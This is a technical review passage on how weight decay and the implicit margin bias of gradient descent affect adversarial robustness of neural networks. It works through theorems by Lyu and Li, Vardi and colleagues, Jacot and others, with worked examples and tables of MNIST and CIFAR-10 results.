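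Maximizing the normalized margin is equivalent to finding the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a logit margin of at least 1. Lyu and Li also showed that any direction the weights approach in the long run is the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of this minimization problem. At a KKT point, all the margins are at least 1, and the weight vector is a sum, with no negative coefficients, of the margin gradients of the examples whose margin is exactly 1. This is the balance equation above with all other examples removed. To first order, no tiny adjustment of the weights can shorten the vector without pushing the margin of one of the remaining examples below 1.

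Every KKT point is the maximum-margin solution for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it may be only a local optimum, or a saddle point that isn't even locally optimal. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent ends below the largest possible margin. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee that the weights converge to a single direction, and they give a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever.

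Convergence is very slow. Lyu and Li showed that the norm of the weights grows in proportion to (ln t)^(1/L), where t is the training time, so the logits grow in proportion to ln t. Late in training, doubling the logits takes roughly the square of the time already spent. On MNIST, a convolutional network trained at a constant learning rate fitted the training set after about 100 epochs (passes through the data), but its normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 after the same number of epochs. The table shows one network without biases at five stages of this faster training. Its margins are logit margins divided by the product of the layers' norms, a variant that suits networks whose layers scale separately.

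| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The normalized margin rose about 21-fold while test accuracy fell slightly. Lyu and Li also attacked the five networks with L2 perturbations. On test images, robust accuracy was almost the same for all five when perturbations were shorter than 0.2. For longer perturbations, it rose with each stage of training through the fourth. The last stage was clearly better than the first, but at some perturbation sizes it was little or no better than the fourth, although its normalized margin was two and a half times as large. Longer training therefore improved robustness, but not in proportion to the margin. Lyu and Li suggested that the network's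 Lipschitz constant might also have changed during training.

### What explicit decay adds

Even if training already tends toward large normalized margins, weight decay can still affect how fast the weight vector changes direction, how large the logits become and which solution training reaches.

Without weight decay, the examples' gradients shrink as the logits grow, so the weights change direction ever more slowly. Lyu and Li's learning-rate schedule compensates for this, but they had to rewrite the arithmetic to handle losses far below what ordinary floating-point numbers can represent. Weight decay stops the logits from growing, so the gradients stay large enough to keep changing the weights' direction. However, the weights then move toward a balance among many examples, and they reach the maximum margin only in the limit as the decay goes to zero.

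Weight decay also sets the scale of the logits. Without it, the scale in a network that fits its training data depends on when training stops. With decay, the scale settles at a level that depends on λ, whether training runs for 200 epochs or 2,000. The scale affects the confidence of the predictions and the gradients available to an attack such as PGD, but it does not move the decision boundary.

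Wei and colleagues simulated the effect of weight decay on the choice of solution. They trained a two-layer network on 200 artificial examples with 20 inputs each, starting from large random weights. They ran 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, once with λ = 0.0005 and once with no penalty, and repeated the comparison 20 times. The training error reached zero within 50 steps. After that, the penalized network developed a larger normalized margin and better test accuracy than the unpenalized one. In the unpenalized network, few hidden units changed the set of examples on which they were active, and the network behaved much like a linear classifier on features fixed by its random starting weights, a condition known as the kernel regime.

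The decay rate helps explain the difference. With the penalty λ‖w‖², each step removes 2 × 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.01% of every weight. Over 20,000 steps, decay alone would shrink the starting weights to about 14% of their original size, so the features had to come increasingly from the data. Lyu and Li's theorem implies that a network without decay would also eventually leave its starting point, but it does not show that 20,000 steps are enough.

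Wei and colleagues supported the simulation with a case they could analyse exactly. Only two of the d input numbers carry information about the class, and the rest are random. A classifier restricted to the kernel regime still has a substantial error rate even with d² training examples. For a two-layer network, the global minimizer of the weakly penalized loss has an error at most on the order of √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples, so the error is small once n is well above d. The comparison favours weight decay over staying near the starting weights, but it does not show that decay beats long training without it. It also concerns accuracy on new data, not robustness to attacks.

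It also assumes that training finds the global minimizer. Wei and colleagues proved this only for two-layer networks of infinite width, trained by a form of gradient descent with added noise and with smooth units instead of ReLUs. In a finite deep network, training with weight decay may stop at a solution far from the global minimizer, just as training without it may stop at a poor KKT point.

### From the normalized margin to the input margin

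A large normalized margin does guarantee some distance between the training points and the boundary. Consider a fully connected ReLU network without biases whose output is a single score, with the sign of the score giving the class. Its weight matrices are W₁ to W_L. The product of their spectral norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, and the Frobenius norms are at least as large, so

Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖_F · ‖W₂‖_F · … · ‖W_L‖_F.

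The next step uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means: the L-th root of a product of L positive numbers is never larger than their average. The squared Frobenius norms of the layers add up to ρ², so their average is ρ²/L. The product of the squared norms is therefore at most (ρ²/L)^L, and taking the square root gives

‖W₁‖_F · ‖W₂‖_F · … · ‖W_L‖_F ≤ ρ^L / L^(L/2).

To change the class of a training example, an attacker has to bring its score to zero. The score is at least γρ^L in absolute value, where γ is the normalized margin, and it changes by at most the Lipschitz constant times the length of the perturbation. Dividing one by the other gives

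input margin ≥ γ · L^(L/2).

For one layer, the bound is exact. The running example has the single weight vector (3, 4) and a score of 1 at the point (0.2, 0.1), so both the normalized margin and the input margin are 1/5 = 0.2. For 20 layers, the factor L^(L/2) is about 10¹³, but it only offsets the effect of depth on the normalized margin. The same inequality limits the score of an input x to ‖x‖ρ^L/L^(L/2), so deep networks have tiny normalized margins.

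With two layers, the bound can already be smaller than the true distance. A network with two hidden ReLUs, one active where the score is positive and the other where it is negative, can compute the same score, 3x₁ + 4x₂. If the layers have equal norms, the squared weights add up to 20. The normalized margin is then 1/20, and the bound guarantees a distance of 2/20 = 0.1. The true distance is still 0.2, because the boundary has not moved. The bound is smaller because it includes the weights of both hidden units, although only one is active at any input.

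In larger networks, the bound's looseness multiplies across layers. A 100 × 100 matrix that rotates its input has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10, so five such layers make the guarantee 100,000 times too small. The product of spectral norms is itself pessimistic, since it assumes that each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Unequal layer norms loosen the bound further, so it also depends on how scale is divided among the layers.

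The largest normalized margin among Lyu and Li's networks was 0.00118. It was normalized by the product of layer norms, so the factor L^(L/2) does not apply. Read directly as a guaranteed distance, it would be less than a third of one brightness step in a single pixel. The guaranteed distance for a convolutional network is even smaller, because applying the same weights at many positions requires a further correction. The attacks separated the five networks only at perturbations longer than 0.2, about 170 times 0.00118.

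Weight decay can raise this lower bound by turning the weights toward a direction with a larger normalized margin. The input margin may still be far smaller than the data allow. For some data sets, even networks with the largest normalized margin are provably easy to fool.

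## Why a network with the largest normalized margin can still be fooled

In a linear classifier without a constant term, maximizing the normalized margin also maximizes the smallest input margin. With even one hidden layer, this is no longer guaranteed. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) described data that a two-layer ReLU network can classify very robustly. They proved that every KKT point of the margin problem on such data is a network that small perturbations can fool.

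### Two networks for the same data

Vardi and colleagues use d training points in d dimensions to illustrate the conflict. The i-th point has √d in its i-th coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Half the points belong to class A, which the network should give a positive score, and half to class B. With d = 10,000, every point has length 100 and any two points are about 141 apart.

Both networks in the illustration have one hidden unit per training point, with an output weight of 1 if the point is in class A and −1 if it is in class B. In the first network, unit i computes ReLU(0.02xᵢ − 1), where xᵢ is the i-th coordinate of the input. In the second, unit i computes ReLU(0.01xᵢ). Both networks give every class A point a score of 1 and every class B point a score of −1.

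The first network is hard to fool. At the i-th training point, unit i outputs 1 and every other unit is well below its threshold. An attacker has to change some coordinate by at least 50 to turn off unit i or activate another unit, so no perturbation shorter than 50 can change the prediction.

In the second network, every other unit is exactly at its threshold. Suppose the attacker takes a class A point and raises the 5,000 coordinates that belong to class B by 0.02 each. Each of the 5,000 corresponding units then subtracts 0.0002 from the score, which brings it to zero. The perturbation's length is only 0.02 × √5,000 ≈ 1.41.

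Yet the second network has the larger normalized margin. A two-layer network with biases in its hidden layer can still be homogeneous if the biases are counted as weights. Rescaling each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms does not change the scores. Afterward, the squared weights add up to 200 in the second network and about 20,000 in the first, so the normalized margins are 1/200 and about 1/20,000. Most of the difference comes from the first network's biases. They make the network robust by keeping each unit inactive near the other training points, but they add to the weight norm without raising any training point's logit margin.

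### How one perturbation defeats every KKT point

The general theorem assumes n training inputs of length √d that are nearly orthogonal. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, n can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). This means n can be about d/3 if the inputs are exactly orthogonal, but only about √d, up to a logarithmic factor, if their directions are random. Each class must contain at least a fraction c of the examples.

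A robust network exists for all such data, built like the first network above, and fooling it on any training example takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d. At a KKT point, by contrast, the vector

z = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

defeats every training example for a suitable η, where yᵢ is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The attacker subtracts z from class A examples and adds it to class B examples. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/n)/c. If n is a fixed fraction of d, this length stays bounded however large d becomes, while the distance between the examples grows like √d. The same z works for every KKT point, whatever the network's width or starting weights.

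The proof uses the form of the weights at a KKT point. If hidden unit j has output weight vⱼ, its incoming weight vector is

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ aᵢⱼyᵢxᵢ, with every aᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

A unit with a positive output weight therefore points toward class A examples and away from class B examples, and a unit with a negative output weight does the opposite. Each training input has an inner product of d with itself and at most p with any other. Since np is less than d/3, the inner product of wⱼ with Σ yᵢxᵢ has the same sign as vⱼ, or is zero. Subtracting z from a class A example can therefore only lower the inputs to units with positive output weights and raise the inputs to units with negative ones, and both changes push the score toward class B.

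Some negative units may be inactive at first, so raising their inputs has no immediate effect. Vardi and colleagues show that these inputs cannot be far below zero, so a small part of z brings every negative unit to its threshold. The rest of z has to lower the score from 1 to −1. The score starts at 1 because, on such data, every training example has the smallest logit margin that the problem allows. The negative units must also respond strongly enough to give class B examples a score of −1, so an η of about 1/(cn) is sufficient. The sum of n nearly orthogonal inputs has a length of about √(nd), and multiplying this by η gives z a length of about √(d/n)/c.

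Vardi and colleagues also tested data sets too large for the theorem to cover. They trained two-layer networks on random points with input dimension d up to 1,000, using up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 at the largest d). They built a single perturbation direction from the examples on or near the margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set. A perturbation in this direction, with length well below √d, still fooled the network on all of those examples. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

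### The consequence for weight decay

Vardi and colleagues studied training without a penalty, but their theorem also applies to very weak weight decay. Wei and colleagues proved that as λ approaches zero, the normalized margin of the penalized loss's global minimizer approaches the largest possible value. A network with the largest normalized margin is a KKT point, so z fools it. z also fools the global minimizer when λ is positive but small enough, because it moves the scores so far past zero that a slightly different network would still be wrong. A better optimizer would not help on these data, since even the exact solution is easy to fool.

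Part of the argument still holds at a practical λ. Wherever the gradients of the penalty and the loss cancel, each hidden unit's weights are again a sum of training inputs with the signs given above, though the coefficients now depend on how much each example still contributes to the loss. Moving along z therefore pushes every score toward the wrong class at any λ. But the bound on the length of z relies on the margins being equal at a KKT point, so the theorem doesn't give the distance an attacker would need at λ = 0.0005.

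The theorem also does not cover deeper networks or most real data. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs each, it applies to at most 1,024 training examples, and only if they are orthogonal. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples, and many of them are similar. Vardi and colleagues extended the result to larger data sets in which only the examples exactly on the margin meet the conditions, but it then guarantees an attack only on those examples.

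### Clustered data and new examples

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the nearly orthogonal examples with nearly orthogonal clusters. Each of the k clusters has a centre of length √d and belongs entirely to one class. Each example is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. The training set can be much larger than the input dimension, and it needs only about k examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

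With high probability over the training set, every KKT point classifies almost all new examples correctly, but a single shared perturbation makes it misclassify almost all of them. This perturbation has the same form as before, with the cluster centres in place of the training inputs. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/k)/c, where k is the number of clusters and c is now the smaller of the two classes' shares of the clusters. A two-layer network with one unit per cluster would withstand perturbations of length up to √d/8. The trained network therefore becomes easier to fool as k grows, while this bound for the robust network stays the same.

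Frei and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the KKT networks to a linear classifier whose weight vector is the signed sum of all k cluster centres. This classifier is sensitive to changes in all k directions, so an attacker can combine small changes in each. The KKT networks are not linear, but they are also sensitive to all k directions. The robust network responds only to the direction of the example's own cluster.

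The theorem's conditions are hard to meet when the clusters are broad. For σ = 1 and exactly orthogonal centres, even two clusters require about 1.4 million input dimensions. For tight clusters with σ = 1/√d, 3,072 dimensions are enough for nine clusters. The theorem shows that a network can have high accuracy and a large normalized margin but poor robustness, though its conditions do not match an image data set.

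### Changing the activation or the labels

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed a different activation for data of this kind. They scale the cluster centres to length 1 and replace the ReLU output of a unit with

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For larger p and an input of length 1, the activation multiplies the ReLU output by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and the input, so a unit responds much less to inputs not closely aligned with its weights. The network remains homogeneous of degree 2.

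For a class with six clusters, one unit can point toward the average of the orthogonal cluster centres, where its cosine with each centre is 1/√6. To give each centre a score of 1, the product of its output weight and the norm of its incoming weights must be 6^(p/2). The sum of squared weights is then at least 2 × 6^(p/2), which is 4.9 for p = 1 and 29.4 for p = 3. With six separate units, one per centre, the minimum sum is 12 at any p. An L2 penalty therefore favours the single unit over the separate units with ordinary ReLUs (p = 1), but favours the separate units with p = 3.

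Min and Vidal proved that perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K, where K is the total number of clusters, can fool the averaging classifier. With ten clusters, that length is 0.32. Separate units withstand perturbations of length up to almost 0.71 when p is at least 2. Min and Vidal conjectured, but did not prove, that training from small starting weights finds each of these solutions, the second when p is 3 or somewhat more. In support, they analysed the early phase of training and ran simulations with ten clusters, in which networks learned the class averages at p = 1 and the individual cluster centres at p = 3.

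In networks trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, larger p gave higher robust accuracy against an L∞ attack, and clean accuracy was slightly better than with ordinary ReLUs. But the hidden units did not learn the individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved the ordinary ReLU part of the conjecture for a two-layer network with fixed output weights and exactly orthogonal clusters. In this setting, gradient descent from small starting weights makes each hidden unit's weight vector an almost equal average of cluster centres. The proof covers a finite training time, so the weakness does not depend on reaching a KKT point, which can take an extremely long time.

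Li and colleagues' remedy is to train the network with labels for the individual clusters instead of just the classes, so that it learns the centres separately. The two-class classifier derived from this network withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d, the best possible order. They report that finer labels also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even with standard training. Unlike weight decay, this remedy requires someone to know the subgroups and label them.

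### Input directions that the data never use

The perturbations above are combinations of training examples or cluster centres. A trained network can also be sensitive to directions in which the training data do not vary, and in this case theory does predict that weight decay helps.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer unit's weights is a linear combination of training inputs, so if all the inputs lie in a subspace, every gradient does too. Gradient updates therefore leave the part of the weight vector orthogonal to the subspace at its random starting value. This part does not affect the training loss, because its inner product with every training input is zero. But an attacker can add a component orthogonal to the subspace to an input, and then this part of the weight vector affects the score.

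Suppose a linear classifier with two inputs is trained on class A points that are all at (1, 0) and class B points that are all at (−1, 0). Training adjusts w₁ but never w₂, because x₂ is always zero. If training brings w₁ to 3 and w₂ started at 4, the boundary is 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0, which is only 0.6 from each training point. A vertical boundary would be 1 away.

With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², a learning rate of α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the unused weight w₂ by 1 − αλ = 0.99995. It therefore halves in ln 2/0.00005 ≈ 13,900 steps, or about 35 epochs on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128 (391 steps per epoch). The table holds w₁ at 3 to isolate the effect on w₂.

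| Epochs | w₂ | Distance to the boundary (L2) | Distance along x₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 35 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 71 | 1 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 200 | 0.08 | almost 1 | about 37 |

The last column doubles each time w₂ halves. The same is true of a multilayer network if its other weights stay fixed, because halving the unused part of every first-layer weight vector has the same effect on the score as halving an orthogonal perturbation. The calculation assumes a constant learning rate, but engineers often lower it during training. If they lower it to 0.01, each later halving takes about 350 epochs.

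*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) analyses the nonlinear case. Only the first layer is trained, and its initial weights have variance 1/d, where d is the input dimension. Let ℓ be the number of dimensions orthogonal to the data and r the fraction of hidden units active at a given input. With high probability, the gradient of the score in the orthogonal directions has a norm of at least √(rℓ/(2d)). If half the units are active and 90% of the dimensions are orthogonal to the data, this lower bound is 0.47, however long training lasts.

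Melamed and colleagues also proved that moving along a single direction orthogonal to the subspace can change the prediction for any input in the subspace, provided enough units are active at that input. When a fixed fraction of the dimensions is unused, a perturbation no longer than a constant times the input's score is enough. The proof requires ℓ to be much larger than the number of hidden units. With 3,072 input dimensions, it covers networks of only about eight units, though they regard this as a limitation of their method.

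With an L2 penalty, the upper bound on the orthogonal gradient after T steps is

(1 − αλ)^T √(2rℓ/d).

Unlike the weak-decay theorem, this bound holds at any λ, even if training does not find a global minimizer. Without decay, training can reduce the relative importance of the unused weights only by enlarging the other weights, which happens very slowly once the network fits its data.

There is little direct evidence that weight decay improves robustness. Melamed and colleagues tested it on sets of 7 and 25 points, where it moved the boundary away from the data in directions orthogonal to the data subspace. On MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, they instead varied the size of the first layer's starting weights. With smaller starting weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks confined to orthogonal directions both needed larger perturbations. Smaller starting weights had almost no effect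 on attacks within the data subspace, where the perturbation z of Vardi and colleagues lies.

Natural images vary mostly along a small number of directions, but they do not lie exactly in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance. The remaining directions still carry some signal, so training may increase the weights along them while decay shrinks those weights. If the decay is weak, the classifier may rely on these low-variance directions, as in Tanay and Griffin's experiments.

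### Minimum and average margin

Even where a larger normalized margin means that the closest training example is farther from the boundary, the other examples may end up closer to it. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, measured this in logistic regression on MNIST zeros and ones, which a linear boundary can separate perfectly. They tracked the minimum margin (the smallest distance from any training image to the boundary) and the average margin (the mean distance over all images).

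During gradient descent, the minimum margin rose toward that of an SVM without a penalty, as theory predicts. The average margin dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling even after the training error reached zero. It also fell on test images. The smallest changes that fooled the classifier became harder to see as training continued.

Tanay and Griffin's account of tilting fits this pattern. As the weights grow during training, the boundary tilts to fit the examples with small margins, and the mean distance from the examples to the boundary falls. Weight decay strong enough to keep the weights small would limit the tilt.

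Wu and Yu note that the two margins need not conflict on highly symmetric data. They saw a similar decline in the average margin of deep networks, although they could only approximate the distances there. They propose rewarding the average margin directly, with a cap on each example's distance so that outliers do not dominate.

Stronger decay helps less on the nearly orthogonal data that Vardi and colleagues study. All training examples have the same logit margin at a KKT point, so no small group of hard examples pushes the boundary toward the rest. The network is easy to fool because its hidden units respond to many directions at once, and giving the examples more equal influence does not change that.

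## How rescaling between layers weakens the penalty as depth grows

Training can lower the L2 penalty of a deep network without changing any prediction by shrinking one layer's weights and enlarging another's. Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that this makes weight decay "ineffective" in deep networks and leaves them prone to overfitting and easier to attack. Extra sensitivity does add less to the penalty as depth grows, but the penalty still limits sensitivity.

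### Moving scale between layers

The earlier example network, which has two hidden ReLUs, computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂. One version has incoming weights (3, 4) and (−3, −4) and output weights 1 and −1. Since ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c, multiplying the first layer's weights by c and dividing the second layer's by c leaves the score the same at every input.

| c | Squared norm, first layer | Squared norm, second layer | Sum | Product of the two norms |
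|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.5 | 200.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 52 | 10 |
| 0.447 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 50 | 52 | 10 |

The sum, which weight decay penalizes, varies tenfold. The boundary stays 0.2 from the point (0.2, 0.1) throughout.

Now take a network with L weight matrices and multiply each matrix W_l by a positive number γ_l. If the γ_l multiply to 1, the function stays the same. The penalty becomes the sum of the terms γ_l²‖W_l‖², where ‖W_l‖ is the Frobenius norm. The γ_l cancel in the product of these terms, so the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives

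penalty ≥ L · (‖W₁‖² · … · ‖W_L‖²)^(1/L) = L · P^(2/L),

where P is the product of the norms. The two sides are equal when all the layers have the same norm, as in the third row of the table. Liu and colleagues obtained the same minimum with Lagrange multipliers.

Doubling the norm of one matrix doubles P, so the smallest penalty rises by a factor of 4^(1/L), the same as for doubling the logits. This factor is 2 for two matrices and about 1.09 for sixteen. Liu and colleagues give 2^(1/L), which is the factor by which each layer's norm rises after rebalancing and does not follow from their squared penalty.

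### Is weight decay ineffective in deep networks?

Doubling P raises the smallest penalty by less as L grows, but the rise does not shrink to zero. If every layer starts with a norm of 1, the penalty rises from 2 to 4 with two matrices, an increase of 2, and from 16 to 17.45 with sixteen, an increase of 1.45. In the limit of infinite depth, the increase is still ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Liu and colleagues take the Lth-layer limit to mean that the penalty no longer rises, because the factor by which it is multiplied approaches 1. But the factor approaches 1 because the starting penalty grows with the number of layers while the increase stays above 1.39.

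Depth matters more when P is already large.

| Product of norms P | Smallest penalty, 2 matrices | Smallest penalty, 16 matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 21.3 |
| 100 | 200 | 28.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 37.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 90.0 |

Raising P from 100 to 1,000 increases the penalty by 1,800 with two matrices but by only 9.5 with sixteen. The penalty still rises with P in both cases, so any limit on the penalty also limits P.

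If the logit margin equals P, Wei and colleagues' rough formula for the penalized loss is e^(−P) plus the penalty. At λ = 0.0005, this total is smallest at P = 6.9 for two matrices and at P = 8.8 for sixteen. λ would have to rise to 0.0027 to bring the deeper network back to 6.9. The two margins differ little because the loss is already so low that a larger margin barely reduces it. The weaker penalty on sensitivity could matter more for hard examples in real training sets, which a network may be able to fit only by changing its output steeply between nearby points.

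Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, treats the penalty as a cost on functions. The cost R(f) is the smallest squared norm of any weights that compute the function f, so it already allows for every possible rescaling. Minimizing the loss plus λ‖w‖² over weights is equivalent to minimizing the loss plus λR(f) over functions. Jacot proved that, at any input where f is differentiable,

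Σ s_k^(2/L) ≤ R(f)/L,

where the s_k are the singular values of the Jacobian, the matrix of all the logits' gradients with respect to the input. The largest singular value is at least as large as any logit's effective weight norm, and it cannot exceed (R(f)/L)^(L/2). If the cost per layer is 1.5, this limit is 1.5 for two layers and about 26 for sixteen. Weight decay therefore still limits a deep network's sensitivity to its input, but loosely.

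### How training balances the layers

The formula for the smallest penalty describes a trained network only if training actually balances the layers. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, analysed this for gradient flow without weight decay. Let u be the incoming weights of a hidden unit and v its outgoing weights. Multiplying u by c and dividing v by c does not change the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to c is zero. At c = 1 this gives

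u · ∇ᵤ loss = v · ∇ᵥ loss.

Gradient flow changes ‖u‖² at a rate of −2u · ∇ᵤ loss and ‖v‖² at a rate of −2v · ∇ᵥ loss. These rates are equal, so the difference ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² stays constant. Summing this difference over the units shows that the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers is also constant. Du and colleagues extended this result to convolutional layers.

Gradient flow thus preserves balance between layers but does not create it. Common initialization schemes start with small differences between the layers' squared norms, and these differences stay small. Two layers that start with squared norms of 50 and 2 keep their difference of 48.

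Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) showed in *Neural Mechanics* that weight decay with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² shrinks the difference by a factor of e^(−2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps, or 18 epochs on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128. After 200 epochs, a difference of 48 would shrink to 0.02.

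Finite step sizes add a second term, which favours whichever layer has had the larger gradients. Kunin and colleagues checked the full formula on VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, trained without normalization on a reduced version of the ImageNet photo dataset. The formula matched the measured differences between two neighbouring layers almost perfectly. When weight decay was strong enough, the differences decayed exponentially to zero.

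### The bias toward low rank

Depth also changes which functions have a small penalty. Without ReLUs, a deep network multiplies its input by a single matrix, and the smallest penalty for computing that matrix is L · Σ s_k^(2/L), where the s_k are now the matrix's singular values. A matrix with singular values 2 and 0 therefore has a larger penalty than one with singular values 1 and 1 when L = 1, the same penalty when L = 2, and a smaller one when L > 2.

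| Layers | Cost of singular values 2 and 0 | Cost of singular values 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 17.4 | 32 |

With one layer, the penalty is lower for the second matrix, which does not lengthen any perturbation. With sixteen layers, it is lower for the first, which doubles the length of a perturbation in one direction and removes any perturbation in the other. As depth goes to infinity, the penalty per layer approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank of the matrix.

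Jacot extended this to networks with ReLUs. As depth grows, the penalty per layer approaches a value between two notions of the function's rank. The lower is the largest rank of its Jacobian at any input, and the upper is the smallest number of dimensions through which it can pass all its information. For squared-error loss and sufficiently wide networks, Jacot also proved that the global minimizer has approximately rank 1 when the network is deep enough, even if the true function has a higher rank. With more training data, this happens only at greater depths, which suggests that the minimizer has the true rank over a middle range of depths.

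SGD with weight decay has its own pull toward low rank. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from a single example is a matrix of rank 1. Each step adds a batch of these matrices while weight decay shrinks everything added before, so recent batches dominate the weights. From this, Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, derived an upper limit on the rank of

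B ln(2/ε)/(2αλ),

where B is the batch size, α is the learning rate and ε is the relative error allowed in approximating the weights. With B = 128, α = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 3.8 million, far above the width of ordinary layers. The theorem therefore does not force low rank at ordinary settings. But when Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10, stronger decay did lower the average rank. The low rank had only a marginal effect on generalization. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) gives a sharper result for two-layer networks, where weight decay brings the trained weight matrix close to one of rank two. Whether the proof extends to deeper networks remains open.

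### Whether low rank makes a network easier to attack

At a fixed Frobenius norm, a matrix of lower rank has a larger spectral norm, which is the most it can stretch any input. A 100 × 100 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 10 has a spectral norm of 1 if its singular values are all equal, and 10 if its rank is 1. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether attackers can exploit this. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST and penalized the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, to lower the rank. They also rescaled the first layer after every step to keep its Frobenius norm fixed. As the penalty grew, robust accuracy fell sharply, and the attacks' perturbations aligned with the few dominant singular directions.

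Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern in fully connected networks and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using one of AutoAttack's self-adjusting versions of PGD. Concentrating the weights in a few neurons also lowered robust accuracy. Adversarial training raised it overall, but the relative loss from concentration remained.

Older evidence conflicts with this. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarial training tends to produce low-rank, sparse weights. Combining a nuclear-norm penalty with penalties that promote sparsity improved robustness significantly, though not to the level of adversarial training. The conflict may arise because a nuclear-norm penalty also shrinks the weights overall, an effect that Barsbey and colleagues removed by fixing the Frobenius norm. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026)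 associates higher effective rank, meaning more evenly spread singular values, with robustness to injected noise, which is a different test from an adversarial attack.

Weight decay both shrinks the weights and lowers their rank, so its net effect could be to raise or lower robustness. The closest comparison is Barsbey and colleagues' test of group lasso, a penalty that shrinks the weights while concentrating them in fewer neurons. The concentration eventually outweighed the shrinkage, and robustness fell. But they did not produce these results by varying weight decay, so it remains unclear how much weight decay affects robustness through rank.

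### A penalty that rescaling cannot lower

Liu and colleagues proposed replacing weight decay with a regularizer they call WEISSI, for "weight scale shift invariance". It adds two terms to the loss:

λₑ · ‖W₁‖² · … · ‖W_L‖² + λ_c · Σ ‖W_l‖₁/‖W_l‖,

where ‖W_l‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries. Moving scale between layers changes neither term. Doubling one layer's norm quadruples the first term at any depth, and lowering that term also lowers the product-of-norms bound on the network's sensitivity. The second term favours sparse layers, with most weights close to zero.

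In a balanced network, the first term acts as weight decay whose strength grows with P. Its gradient with respect to W_l is 2W_l times the product of the other layers' squared norms, and balancing makes that product the same for every layer. If the gradients of the loss and the first term cancel for some network, then the gradients of the loss and an ordinary L2 penalty with λ = λₑP^(2−2/L) cancel for its balanced version. Training with a fixed λ may not stay at that point, but apart from rescaling between layers, the first term creates no points of cancellation that weight decay lacks.

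The choice of λ therefore matters in the comparison. Liu and colleagues kept weight decay at λ = 0.0001 in every experiment but varied WEISSI's coefficients between networks, with λₑ ranging from 10⁻⁶ on MNIST to 10⁻³¹ for VGG16. They used no batch normalization because it makes a network insensitive to the scale of its weights. For the deep convolutional networks, they also left the output layer's norm unsquared in the first term, which gives up invariance between that layer and the others.

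The MNIST experiments used a fully connected network (MLP) with two hidden layers and a convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional layers. Adversarial training used L∞ perturbations of up to 0.01. The attacks were FGSM and PGD-10 with ε = 0.03. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Network | Training | Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Standard | Weight decay | 96.98 | 88.05 | 87.68 |
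| MLP | Standard | WEISSI | 97.66 | 90.22 | 90.09 |
| CNN | Standard | Weight decay | 98.73 | 92.28 | 92.22 |
| CNN | Standard | WEISSI | 98.83 | 94.32 | 93.85 |
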